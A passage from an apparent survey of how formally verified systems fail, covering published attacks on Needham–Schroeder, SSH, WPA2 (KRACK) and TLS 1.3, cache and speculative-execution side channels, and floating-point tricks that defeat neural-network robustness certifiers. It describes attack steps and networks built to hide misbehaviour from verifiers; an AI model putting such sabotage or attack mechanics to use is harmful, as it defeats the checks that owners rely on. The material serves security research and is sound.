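Driscoll pointed out that rare faults seldom reach the literature. Failures of verified systems can also be hard to recognize, because they may appear in a repair log as a bad sensor or an operator's mistake, with no mention that a proof had assumed the sensor would work.

#### The missing comparison

Suppose a verified system has four faults in a year. To judge whether this is good, we would want to compare it with a similar system built for the same job by equally skilled people without formal methods, but clients almost never pay for both.

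Woodcock and colleagues compare the Multos authority with industry averages instead. It had four faults in 100,000 lines, or 0.04 per thousand, while organisations typically produce between 1.0 and 7.5 per thousand, depending on the maturity of their development process. Even the lowest of these rates is 25 times that of Multos. But the Multos developers also used a programming language that rules out many common errors, and the client was paying for the highest level of security certification, so some of the advantage must come from the language and from careful engineers. The averages also may not count faults over the same period.

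Inmos, the manufacturer of the transputer, came closest to a proper experiment when it ran a conventional development of the chip's floating-point unit alongside the formal one. The formal version was ready at least three months sooner, and each month of delay would have cost an estimated $1 million. Woodcock and colleagues report this time difference but give no fault count for the conventional version.

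## Attacks on security protocols that had been proved secure

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages by which two computers establish each other's identity and agree on secret keys. Attackers, unlike storms and worn sensors, search for the weak point in a safety argument. Security researchers also build careers on publishing such weak points, so a broken protocol is more likely to be reported than a faulty pump.

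Any security proof for a protocol needs a threat model. In the usual one, the attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, replay and forge messages, but cannot decrypt a message without the key. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, justifies assuming perfect encryption by arguing that no protocol could be secure without it. Other proofs drop this assumption and bound the chance that an attacker with limited computing power succeeds. Either way, the proof covers only what the attacker can do in the model, so a real attacker may still succeed by doing something else.

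### Needham–Schroeder and the dishonest participant

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that uses public-key encryption to let two parties confirm each other's identity. Anyone can encrypt a message with a party's public key, but only that party can decrypt it. Each side picks a nonce, a random number used in a single run of the protocol.

Suppose Alice wants to connect to her bank. Her nonce is N<sub>A</sub>, the bank's is N<sub>B</sub>, and curly brackets with a name after them mean that only the named party can decrypt the contents. If both sides already know each other's public keys, three messages remain:

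| Step | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bank | {N<sub>A</sub>, Alice} Bank |
| 2 | Bank | Alice | {N<sub>A</sub>, N<sub>B</sub>} Alice |
| 3 | Alice | Bank | {N<sub>B</sub>} Bank |

Only the bank could have decrypted the first message, so when N<sub>A</sub> comes back, Alice concludes that she has reached the bank. When N<sub>B</sub> comes back, the bank concludes that it has reached Alice.

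Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham himself analysed the protocol in a logic now known by their initials, BAN. Its rules determine what each party may believe after receiving a message. Working by hand, they derived that both parties would believe they shared the nonces as secrets. But BAN logic dealt with the beliefs of trustworthy parties, and its inventors did not try to cover a participant who cheats.

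Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, published an attack by just such a participant in 1995, 17 years after the protocol appeared. Let the cheat be a shop with its own legitimate public key, and suppose that Alice decides to connect to it:

| Step | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Shop | {N<sub>A</sub>, Alice} Shop |
| 2 | Shop, posing as Alice | Bank | {N<sub>A</sub>, Alice} Bank |
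| 3 | Bank | Alice, but the shop intercepts it | {N<sub>A</sub>, N<sub>B</sub>} Alice |
| 4 | Shop | Alice | {N<sub>A</sub>, N<sub>B</sub>} Alice |
| 5 | Alice | Shop | {N<sub>B</sub>} Shop |
| 6 | Shop, posing as Alice | Bank | {N<sub>B</sub>} Bank |

The shop cannot decrypt the bank's reply, so it passes the reply to Alice. The message looks exactly like the reply she expects from the shop, so she decrypts it and sends N<sub>B</sub> back to the shop. The bank now believes it is talking to Alice, although she never contacted the bank.

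Lowe then showed in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* that a model checker could find the attack. He gave the intruder in his model every ability he expected a real one to have, including an ordinary user's account. The checker confirmed that Alice can be sure the party she meant to reach took part, which is half of the protocol's purpose. It found the attack when Lowe tested whether the bank can be equally sure about Alice.

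The repair is for the bank to include its own name in the encrypted part of its reply. Alice will then see "Bank" where she expects "Shop" and stop. The checker found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system with one party on each side and one run each. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. This result assumed perfect encryption, but Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved the repaired protocol secure with encryption that meets standard, precisely defined requirements.

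Lowe calls the earlier published proof "incorrect", though it could be read more charitably as valid for a network on which no account holder cheats. By the time Lowe was writing, businesses were moving onto the internet, and nobody could reasonably assume that all its users were honest.

### SSH and the encrypted length

SSH, the Secure Shell protocol, encrypts remote logins and other traffic between computers. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) called the protocol's existing encryption insecure and proposed several small changes. They proved by hand that the modified versions would keep messages private and intact even if an attacker could submit forged packets and watch the response. *SSH Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (Bellare, 2006), an internet standard, drew on this work to define new ways of encrypting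 SSH traffic.

In 2009, researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, found an attack that the proof did not cover. An SSH packet begins with a 32-bit number that gives its length, and SSH encrypts this number along with the rest. Each packet also comes with an authentication code, which shows whether anyone has tampered with the contents. The receiver can check the code only once the whole packet has arrived. To know when that is, it has to decrypt the length and act on it before authenticating it.

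Most SSH connections at the time used a method of encryption called CBC, which works on blocks of, say, 16 bytes. The receiver recovers each block of text, p, from the encrypted block c by

$$p_i = c_{i-1} \oplus D(c_i)$$

Here D is decryption with the secret key, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying ⊕ twice with the same string cancels out. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, exploit this as follows:

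1. The attacker records an encrypted block c\*, whose text p\* they want to read, and the encrypted block before it, c<sub>prev</sub>.
2. When the connection is quiet, the attacker sends c\* to the server as the start of a new packet.
3. The server decrypts it to some text p′, reads the first 32 bits of p′ as a length, and waits for that much data.
4. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time until the server reports a wrong authentication code and closes the connection.
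5. The amount of data sent gives the attacker the length, which is the first 32 bits of p′.

If c<sub>last</sub> is the last encrypted block that the server received before the attack, then

$$p^* = c_{prev} \oplus c_{last} \oplus p'$$

The attacker has seen both encrypted blocks, and so can work out the first 32 bits of p\* without ever learning the key.

The attack would always work against a server that accepts any length, but it would take about 134 million blocks on average. OpenSSH, by far the most common SSH software, rejected any length that was above 256 kilobytes or did not fit a whole number of blocks. A random length passes both checks about once in 262,144 attempts, and a failed attempt ends the connection. But some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password each time. An attacker who chose the right moments could then recover 32 bits with at most 16,400 connections.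 A simpler version recovers 14 bits about once in 16,384 attempts.

Albrecht and colleagues tested the full attack on a server they had altered to make the first check succeed more often. On an unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 bits in the time they had. The practical danger was therefore modest, though far greater than one would expect of strong encryption.

#### What the 2002 model left out

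In Bellare and colleagues' model, the receiver gets a complete encrypted packet and returns either the message or a single kind of error. The model has no length field, so an attacker in it cannot send half a packet and watch the server wait for the rest. The model therefore makes a false assumption about surrounding software, the code that collects incoming data.

The experiments attacked OpenSSH's old scheme, which Bellare and colleagues had already called insecure, so they did not directly refute the theorem. But Albrecht and colleagues show that the same attack would work on one of the proved variants if a programmer added that variant to OpenSSH in the obvious way. The variant starts each packet with a fresh random block, and an attacker could send a block of their choice instead, which would make the attack easier than on the unproved original. Three other proved variants resist the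 attack, although the proof did not consider it.

Programmers might have tried to repair SSH by moving the length checks to after the authentication check, or by dropping them, but either change would have made the attack succeed every time. OpenSSH's developers first made the two length errors look alike to an outsider, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. In their next release, they made counter mode, one of the three resistant variants, the preferred option. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, then proved counter mode secure in a new model that lets packets arrive in pieces. They wrote that the attacks "partially invalidate" the 2002 analysis.

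### WPA2 and the key that a client installs twice

WPA2 has long been the standard way to encrypt Wi-Fi traffic. It begins with a handshake, in which a client such as a phone and an access point such as a home router agree on a key. In 2005, Changhua He and four colleagues published a hand-written proof that the handshake produces a secret key, even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other researchers had proved the encryption itself secure, provided that no nonce is used twice with the same key. In WPA2, the nonce is a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one with each packet.

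The handshake has four messages:

1. The access point sends the client a random number.
2. The client picks its own random number, derives the key from both numbers and the shared password, and sends its number to the access point.
3. The access point derives the same key and confirms this to the client.
4. The client installs the key, sets the nonce to zero and sends an acknowledgement. The access point then installs the key too.

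Radio links lose messages, so the access point sends the third message again if no acknowledgement arrives. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven turned this into an attack called KRACK. The attacker sits between the two devices and blocks the acknowledgement. When the third message arrives again, the client reinstalls the same key and resets the nonce to zero, so its next packets reuse earlier nonces.

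A repeated nonce matters because WPA2 uses the key and the nonce to generate a string of bits, the keystream, and combines it with the message by XOR (⊕). Suppose the keystream is 0110 and the client encrypts the message 1100 as 1010. After the reset, it encrypts 0101 with the same keystream as 0011. An attacker who XORs the two encrypted messages gets 1001, which equals 1100 ⊕ 0101 because the keystream cancels. If the attacker can guess the first message, they can then compute the second.

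Both theorems were true. The key stayed secret, as He and his colleagues had proved, and the theorem about encryption applied only if nonces never repeated. In *Falling through the KRACKs*, a cryptographer's account of how the flaw survived so long, Green (2017) argues that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately but apparently never together. Vanhoef (2017) writes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that WPA2 had gone more than a decade without any attack except password guessing.

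Joining the two old proofs would not have been enough, however. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, each of which was enough to hide the attack:

- The model did not include the properties of the encryption layer.
- It contained only one of the protocol's several counters, and He and his colleagues took it that this counter never goes back. In devices that follow the standard, it can.
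- It treated the handshake as a straight line of steps, without the loop that leads from an installed key back to installing it again.

Acknowledgements must sometimes have been lost by accident too. Clients would then have reset their nonces, probably without harm, because nobody was recording the traffic. A false assumption often does no damage, as with most of the TCAS advisories that pilots disregarded, but an attacker who knows which assumption is false can choose when to create the conditions in which it does.

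#### Repairs with and without a proof

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017 and argued informally that these would work. The IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that got around both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's. Some used WPA2's sleep mode, which has no obvious connection with security.

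Cremers and colleagues therefore built a much larger model and analysed it with Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. The model covers the handshake, the separate exchange that distributes keys for broadcast traffic, sleep mode and the queue of outgoing messages. They also weakened the usual assumption of perfect encryption. In their model, an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce immediately learns the key. This gives the attacker more power than a real one would have, which makes a security proof in the model stronger.

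Without patches, the model exhibits the KRACK attacks. With two patches in place, the team proved that the keys stay secret and that each side's completed handshake matches exactly one handshake on the other side. The first patch prevents a client from resetting the nonce of a key already in use. The second makes the client delete the broadcast key before going to sleep. Tamarin automatically proved all but three of the about 70 intermediate and final results, in around two hours.

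Cremers and colleagues neither found nor ruled out an attack that makes a client reinstall an old broadcast key, which could let an attacker replay broadcast messages. They also left out side channels, such as the time a computation takes, and mistakes in individual products, which can be serious. According to Green, devices running Android 6 responded to the repeated third message by installing an all-zero key, while iOS and Windows rejected the message.

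### TLS 1.3 and the client that talks to itself

TLS protects web traffic and much else on the internet. Its designers developed version 1.3, released in 2018, alongside an unusual number of security proofs, some written by hand and others produced with automated tools. The original proofs for Needham–Schroeder, SSH and WPA2 were all written by hand, so TLS 1.3 is the only one of the four protocols for which machine-assisted proofs missed an attack.

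A TLS client normally checks a server's certificate. Two computers can skip this step if they already hold a pre-shared key, a secret number that somebody has installed on both. A computer that receives a message made with the key then concludes that the other holder sent it. Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, noticed that this conclusion can fail when one computer uses the same key both as a client and as a server. Suppose Alice and Bob are two such computers:

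1. Alice's client sends a greeting meant for Bob, with evidence that it holds the key.
2. The attacker intercepts the greeting and sends it back to Alice, who is also running a server.
3. Alice's server checks the evidence, finds it valid and replies.
4. The attacker passes the reply to Alice's client, which accepts it and sends a final confirmation.
5. The attacker passes the confirmation to Alice's server.

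Alice's client now treats the connection as a secure one to Bob, who has received nothing. The attacker did not need the key to do this. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS.

#### Two mistakes behind one attack

Nadim Kobeissi, who had worked on one of the proofs, explains in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019) why his team's two kinds of model both missed the attack. The first kind assumed perfect encryption, and the property to prove was that a key connects only the parties to whom it belongs. A client that authenticated itself to itself satisfied this property, so the specification was wrong. The second kind modeled encryption more realistically but assumed that exactly one client and one server shared each key. The TLS standard did not require this, so the environment model was wrong.

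Kobeissi thinks the attack matters little in practice, because a client rarely has anything useful to send itself and he expects the application to treat the data as corrupt and drop the connection. He also points out that such an attack was outside the stated scope of the published proofs. They were meant to rule out more dangerous attacks, which had broken earlier versions of TLS.

His first point is convincing for a web browser but less so for the networks Drucker and Gueron have in mind, where every computer is both client and server. For example, two storage machines, Alice and Bob, might keep copies of each other's files. If a backup that Alice sends to Bob comes back to her own server, the server will accept and store it. Alice will then delete her original, believing that Bob has a copy.

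#### Putting the roles into the key

Drucker and Gueron extended an existing model of key exchange to include the missing assumption, which changed what the theorem guarantees for keys installed this way. Davis, Diemert and colleagues later published new proofs for connections with pre-shared keys in *On the Concrete Security of TLS 1.3 PSK Mode*.

Theorists can repair a proof by stating that only one client and one server may hold each key, but somebody still has to make this true. Kobeissi doubts that anyone could enforce such a rule. An internet standard, Benjamin and Wood (2022), in *Importing External Pre-Shared Keys (PSKs) for TLS 1.3*, offers a way to remove the need for it. Each computer derives a new key from the shared one, and an application can include the names of the client and the server in the calculation:

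$$K_{Alice \to Bob} = \mathrm{KDF}(K,\ \text{client: Alice},\ \text{server: Bob})$$

A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret and some extra data into a new key. If an attacker sends Alice's greeting back to her, her server can detect that it was meant for a server called Bob and reject it. The names are sent unencrypted, so Benjamin and Wood advise against putting anything sensitive in them. The protection works only if application developers choose to include the roles.

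### Progress or pursuit

After each attack, researchers widened the model and proved a new theorem in it. A sceptic could conclude that the proofs are always one attack behind. The earlier models could have covered nonce reuse and Selfie without any new discovery. Cryptographers knew long before 2017 that repeating a nonce is dangerous, and Drucker and Gueron describe Selfie as a type of reflection attack already known elsewhere.

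The wider models cover much more than the attacks that prompted them. Cremers and colleagues let the attacker exploit any repeated nonce, however it comes about, instead of only adding a rule against installing a key twice. They also let the attacker steal the passwords of other users on the network, so their model includes compromised participants much like the one Lowe had to add. An attack on the patched design would have to use something outside this model, such as timing.

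The 2017 repairs to WPA2 rested on informal arguments and lasted about a year. Tamarin found no further attack on the later repairs within the model. This is weak evidence in favour of repairs backed by a proof, because it covers only one protocol and the later repairs benefited from one more round of published attacks.

Kobeissi goes further and suggests that formal verification may be why attacks on the design of TLS 1.3 have been confined to cases like Selfie. This is plausible because some of the proofs excluded attacks that had worked on earlier versions. But he was defending work that included his own, less than a year after the standard came out, whereas Needham–Schroeder lasted 17 years before Lowe broke it and KRACK came 12 years after the WPA2 proof. Long use in a real setting, which Smith thought was how people really come to trust software, is a poor guide for security protocols,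 because an assumption can hold in everyday use until somebody deliberately violates it.

Kr00k, a vulnerability in some Wi-Fi chips, provides a modest test of the wider WPA2 model. The chips kept encrypting and sending data after a client had been disconnected, which the standard does not allow. Cremers and colleagues correctly note that this doesn't invalidate their results, because they analysed the standard and not the chips. The patched design remained sound, but a proof about the standard could not protect owners of faulty chips.

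## Laboratory tests of proved programs on real processors

The Wi-Fi chips with the Kr00k flaw violated a published standard. But a processor that works exactly as its makers intended can also break a proved guarantee, because formal models describe what a processor's instructions compute and mostly leave out the optimizations that make it fast. Researchers can study this gap more precisely than investigators can study a crash, because they can keep the program the same, change one thing about the machine, and see whether the guarantee still holds. Such experiments show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Researchers staged all the attacks described here, and none is evidence that a user was harmed.

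### Constant-time cryptography

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. Programs that share a processor usually share a cache, so one program can often time its own reads to work out which addresses another has read. Suppose an encryption program looks up entry k in a table of 16 entries that starts at address 1000, where k is part of the secret key. If k is 3, the program reads address 1003, so an attacker who learns the address also learns k.

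Cryptographers prevent this by writing constant-time code. *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era* (Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2019) explains that such a program may not branch on a secret, use one to choose a memory address, or give one to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs, as division's often does. The encryption program can obey these rules by reading all 16 entries every time and using arithmetic to keep the one it needs.

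A leakage model turns the rules into mathematics by listing which operations reveal something to an attacker. In the standard model, each read or write reveals its address and each jump reveals its destination. A run of program P on input x therefore produces a leakage trace, the list of everything revealed. In the definition that Barthe, Chuengsatiansup and colleagues (2024), in *Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures*, describe as standard, P is secure if

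$$x \simeq_{pub} x' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Leak}_P(x) = \mathrm{Leak}_P(x')$$

for all inputs x and x′. The sign ≃<sub>pub</sub> means that the two inputs differ only in their secrets. The original lookup program is insecure, because its trace is "read 1003" for one key and "read 1007" for another. The repaired program reads addresses 1000 to 1015 in order, whatever k is.

This model lets the attacker see every address in full, which is more than a real cache reveals. It can leave out the cache itself, because the cache's contents depend only on the sequence of addresses. But the proof assumes that the chip reads only the addresses the program would read if executed one step at a time.

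### Spectre

Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, exploits chips that also read other addresses. When a processor reaches a test whose result is not ready yet, it guesses the result and continues. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the work it did after guessing, but any data it loaded during that work stays in the cache.

Cauligi and colleagues illustrate this with a program of three instructions. It checks that a number is below 4, uses the number to pick an entry from a four-entry public table, and uses that entry to choose an address in a second public table. If the number is 9, the check fails and the program should read nothing. But if the processor predicts that the check will succeed, it reads past the end of the first table, where a byte of the secret key is stored, and uses that byte to choose an address in the second. The program satisfies the constant-time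 definition because it never touches the key when its instructions run in order, but it still leaks a byte of the key on a real chip.

According to *High-Assurance Cryptography in the Spectre Era*, machine-checked proofs that cryptographic code has no timing leaks traditionally assumed that instructions run in sequence. The theorems were still valid for a machine that works this way, but most modern processors don't.

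Cauligi and colleagues repaired the definition by letting the attacker choose every guess and the order in which instructions run. A program is "speculative constant-time" if its trace is independent of the secrets whatever the attacker chooses. They therefore did not have to model how any particular chip guesses, which manufacturers rarely publish. Their tool Pitchfork found violations in real code from three cryptographic libraries, including OpenSSL. OpenSSL's developers had meanwhile changed their security policy to exclude "physical system side channels". The new definition still assumes that the guessing mechanism does not leak secrets.

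### GoFetch

A prefetcher predicts which data a program will need and loads it into the cache early. Older prefetchers use only the addresses a program has accessed. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also examines the data, and if a value looks like an address, it loads whatever is stored there. This speeds up programs that follow long chains of addresses, but the chip may also treat part of a secret as an address even if the program never does.

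In *GoFetch* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues used such a prefetcher in Apple's processors to extract keys from constant-time code. The attacker sends the victim program inputs chosen so that an intermediate result will look like an address only if the attacker has guessed some bits of the key correctly. If the cache shows that the prefetcher activated, the guess was right, and the attacker moves on to the next bits. The *GoFetch* web page lists four successful targets: OpenSSL's Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the RSA decryption supplied with the programming language Go, and two newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers. The complete attacks ran on Apple's M1 chip, and the M2 and M3 behaved similarly. A recent Intel chip also had such a prefetcher, but it activated under stricter conditions and resisted these attacks.

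The researchers describe their targets as constant-time but don't say they were formally proved. A proof would not have prevented the attack, because it works even on programs that follow all the constant-time rules. The researchers don't know which other programs are vulnerable, because checking each one requires slow manual analysis.

#### Warnings before the attack

People had reason to doubt the assumption well before 2024. *SecDMP* (Sprengers, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) traces the history back to researchers who warned about data-dependent prefetchers when these were still only academic proposals. In 2022, a team with the same lead author as that warning found one in the M1 and showed that it could leak data.

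Experiments can also test a leakage model directly. *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* (2020) describes a tool that tested such models on an ARM Cortex-A53 processor and refuted all the ones its developers tried. In one case, they had divided the cache between an attacker and a victim, but the prefetcher crossed the boundary and revealed the victim's accesses. The tests also exposed a mistake in a model of ARM's instructions and another in the researchers' own leakage model.

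Barthe and colleagues wrote leakage models for 18 optimizations that computer architects had proposed but manufacturers had not yet built, and tested 25 implementations of cryptographic algorithms from five popular libraries against them. Every implementation would leak secrets on chips with these optimizations. Some would leak only because of the techniques programmers use to prevent leaks. For instance, a constant-time swap exchanges two values if a secret bit is 1 and otherwise writes them back unchanged, so the program writes to memory either way. One proposed optimization skips any write that would leave memory unchanged. A chip with this optimization would skip the swap's writes when the bit is 0, and the difference in timing could reveal the bit.

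These results are about possible chips, and manufacturers may never build most of the 18 optimizations. But the results show that the constant-time rules depend on design decisions that programmers don't control.

#### Repairs

The simplest fix is to switch the prefetcher off, which programs can do on the M3 and on the Intel chip. For the M1 and M2, someone found a suitable setting in April 2024, but macOS did not support it at the time.

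Switching the prefetcher off only while a program handles secrets slows the program less than keeping it off throughout, but Sprengers and colleagues show that this doesn't fully protect the secrets. A processor loads memory in blocks of, say, 64 bytes. If a secret shares a block with a public number, the program may later read the public number with the prefetcher back on, and the prefetcher can then scan the whole block, including the secret.

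Sprengers and colleagues designed a prefetcher that ignores data marked as secret. They proved that a processor with this prefetcher leaks nothing more than the same processor without it. In their model, constant-time code is secure again if the processor also has a strong hardware defence against Spectre. They built the design into a research processor, where it added 0.5% to the chip's area and slowed programs by 0.36% on average. The proof requires software to mark every secret, and the design cannot protect M1 processors already in use. Outsiders know about Apple's prefetcher only through reverse engineering, and Chen and colleagues observed one behaviour that their own model of it does not explain.

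### seL4, caches and Meltdown

The seL4 microkernel's proof concerns a much larger program than a cipher, and it makes more assumptions about hardware. It assumes that the hardware matches its formal model, that no device overwrites the kernel and, for confidentiality, that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. seL4 also lists some less obvious assumptions:

- Nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it runs within its operating conditions.
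- Hand-written assembly code manages the caches and the stored address translations correctly, and this management does not affect the kernel's behaviour.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers proved conditions to justify this, but the proof checker could not confirm that they had thought of every condition.

In 2016, researchers broke the integrity of a formally verified hypervisor for ARM processors. A hypervisor lets several operating systems share a machine and keeps them apart, and its integrity is the property that protects it from unauthorised changes. The researchers misconfigured the memory system so that the cache and main memory held different values for the same address, and a check on one copy then no longer covered the other. The proof had missed this attack because its hardware model was too simple and had no caches. The researchers also proposed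 a way to verify defences against the attack.

Meltdown, published together with Spectre, describes how secrets can leak from the operating system's memory. When a program on a vulnerable processor tried to read that memory, it got an error, as the manual specified. But before raising the error, the processor briefly let later instructions use the forbidden value, and these could leave traces of it in the cache.

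A Meltdown attack on seL4 would not contradict the proofs that the kernel's code follows its specification and that programs cannot make unauthorised changes, because the attacker only reads. Meltdown reveals secrets through timing, which the confidentiality proof does not cover. NICTA, the Australian research centre behind seL4, had already said in 2013 slides that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels". The developers now also state in their list of assumptions that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute". Meltdown therefore did not refute the theorem, but anyone who took "proved confidential" to mean that secrets were safe on a vulnerable chip was mistaken. This conclusion is based on how Meltdown works, not on a reported attack on seL4.

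#### Time protection

The developers are now trying to bring timing into the proof. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes the aim as "time protection". A malicious program can send a secret to a spy program that it has no permission to contact. It either fills part of the cache or leaves it alone, and the spy can detect the difference by timing its own work. To prevent this leak, the kernel must either give each program its own part of each piece of shared hardware state or reset that state before switching programs. It must also start the spy at a fixed time, so that the length of the reset reveals nothing.

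Large caches can be divided, but the small ones inside each processor core have to be reset. The seL4 researchers tested one x86 platform and two Arm platforms, and all three lacked instructions for resetting much of this state. Some of the features involved could not be switched off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. The kernel can instead try to overwrite a cache with known contents, but Sison's group found that proving this works would require an accurate model of the rules each cache uses to discard data, and manufacturers would have to reveal those rules.

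The group therefore wants manufacturers to accept a new contract between hardware and software. With ETH Zürich, it has built a processor based on the open RISC-V design that has the missing features, including a single instruction that resets all the state in a core and waits until a set time. The proof that seL4 enforces time protection will assume that this instruction works, which is much easier to test than whether any timing channels exist. The proof is not finished, and Sison was still presenting work on *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* in June 2026. Even a finished proof would not cover the x86 and Arm processors that lack the necessary instructions.

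### Robustness certificates for neural networks

Small changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a neural network give it a different label. A robustness certificate rules this out for one image x and one size of change ε:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

Suppose x is a picture of a handwritten 7, its pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and ε is 0.1. If the certificate limits the change to each pixel, it guarantees that the network will give the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than 0.1. It does not guarantee that the label is right or cover other pictures.

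Most programs that issue certificates treat the network as a function on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, 2<sup>53</sup> is an available number but 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 is not, so the computer rounds it back down to 2<sup>53</sup>. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

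In real arithmetic, both sums are 1. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and a graphics processor splits such sums into parts that it calculates in parallel. The order of addition therefore depends on the hardware, the software and sometimes chance.

#### Inputs that defeat certified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit this systematically. They trained one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They then used a verifier called MIPVerify, which in theory either proves that a network is robust around an image or produces a counterexample. Their attack had three steps:

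1. Darken a certified image until the verifier can only just certify it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Find the image within the permitted range that comes closest to getting a different label.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image until rounding errors tip the network over to the different label.

They tried 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five ways of running the network, for 320 cases in all. They succeeded in 82 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. One fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

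Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so their success rate of about a quarter does not measure how often certificates are wrong in general. MIPVerify also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a false certificate could come from either a fault in the verifier itself or a false assumption about the network's arithmetic.

#### A verified certifier

Murray (2026) removed that doubt in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* by attacking the certifier described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025). The certifier has a machine-checked proof and calculates with exact fractions, so it does no rounding itself. The 2025 paper had noted that the certifier's answers hold only if the network also uses real-number arithmetic.

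The certifier computes L, an upper bound on how fast the network's scores can change. If the winning label leads every other label by more than L × ε, no permitted change to the input can overturn it. Because L is usually larger than necessary, the spare margin might absorb the rounding errors.

In Murray's tests, a search produced 30 false certificates for each of three networks, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. For these networks, the changes people care about are between 0.141 and 0.3, and at those sizes Murray found no false certificate for any test image.

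Then Murray altered the MNIST network as an attacker might. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In floating-point arithmetic, adding such a large number rounds away some of the small ones, as in the three-term sum. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But for 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the permitted range that received a different label. Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

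The theorem about the certifier is correct, but the assumption about arithmetic is false for all of these networks. This seems to have had no practical consequences for the ordinary ones.

#### Networks that recognise the machine

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. In a digit-recognition network, they hid a neuron that calculates a sum like the one above. The result depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and some results make the network mislabel images. One such network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

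Another network reacted to the order of addition. Szász and colleagues ran it with two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on an ordinary processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU), and varied how many images it received at once:

| Software and processor | Correct, one image at a time | Correct, ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
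| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

With PyTorch on a GPU, feeding in ten images instead of one was enough to turn an almost useless network into a good one.

The team then tested whether eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three configurations, would detect the hidden behaviour. All detected the network in the table. None detected the networks that reacted to precision or the hardest of those that reacted to order. The failure on the order-sensitive network is more theoretical, since none of the eight environments triggered its bad behaviour.

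These networks are sabotaged, and the saboteur has to know something about the computers that will run them. Jia and Rinard suggest that such sabotage could matter when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from somebody it doesn't trust. The experiments are much weaker evidence about networks a company trains itself.

#### Proving robustness for a particular computer

Murray's repair calculates how far rounding could shift the network's scores and requires that much extra margin. He machine-checked the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified. The repair lowered the share of test images both correctly labelled and certified from 95.40% to 95.17% for the MNIST network, and from 35.95% to 16.96% for the CIFAR-10 network. Using measurements made in higher precision raised the repaired CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The repair still depends on the computer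 following the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, which some specialised chips do not follow.

Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's numbers to multiples of a fixed step so that rounding errors disappear. Szász and colleagues point out that existing methods would also work if the verifier were given the exact precision and order of every operation and the deployed computer never changed them.

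The verification community is still working out what should count as a counterexample. Until recently, the field's annual competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that narrowly missed the required conditions, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges might have to accept both answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the judges now run each proposed counterexample on a CPU with fixed versions of the software. If the network's output misses the target by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They concede that this makes the judging repeatable but doesn't settle borderline cases for other computers. An input that isn't a counterexample on the judges' computer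 may still be one on another.

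## Searches for bugs in verified software

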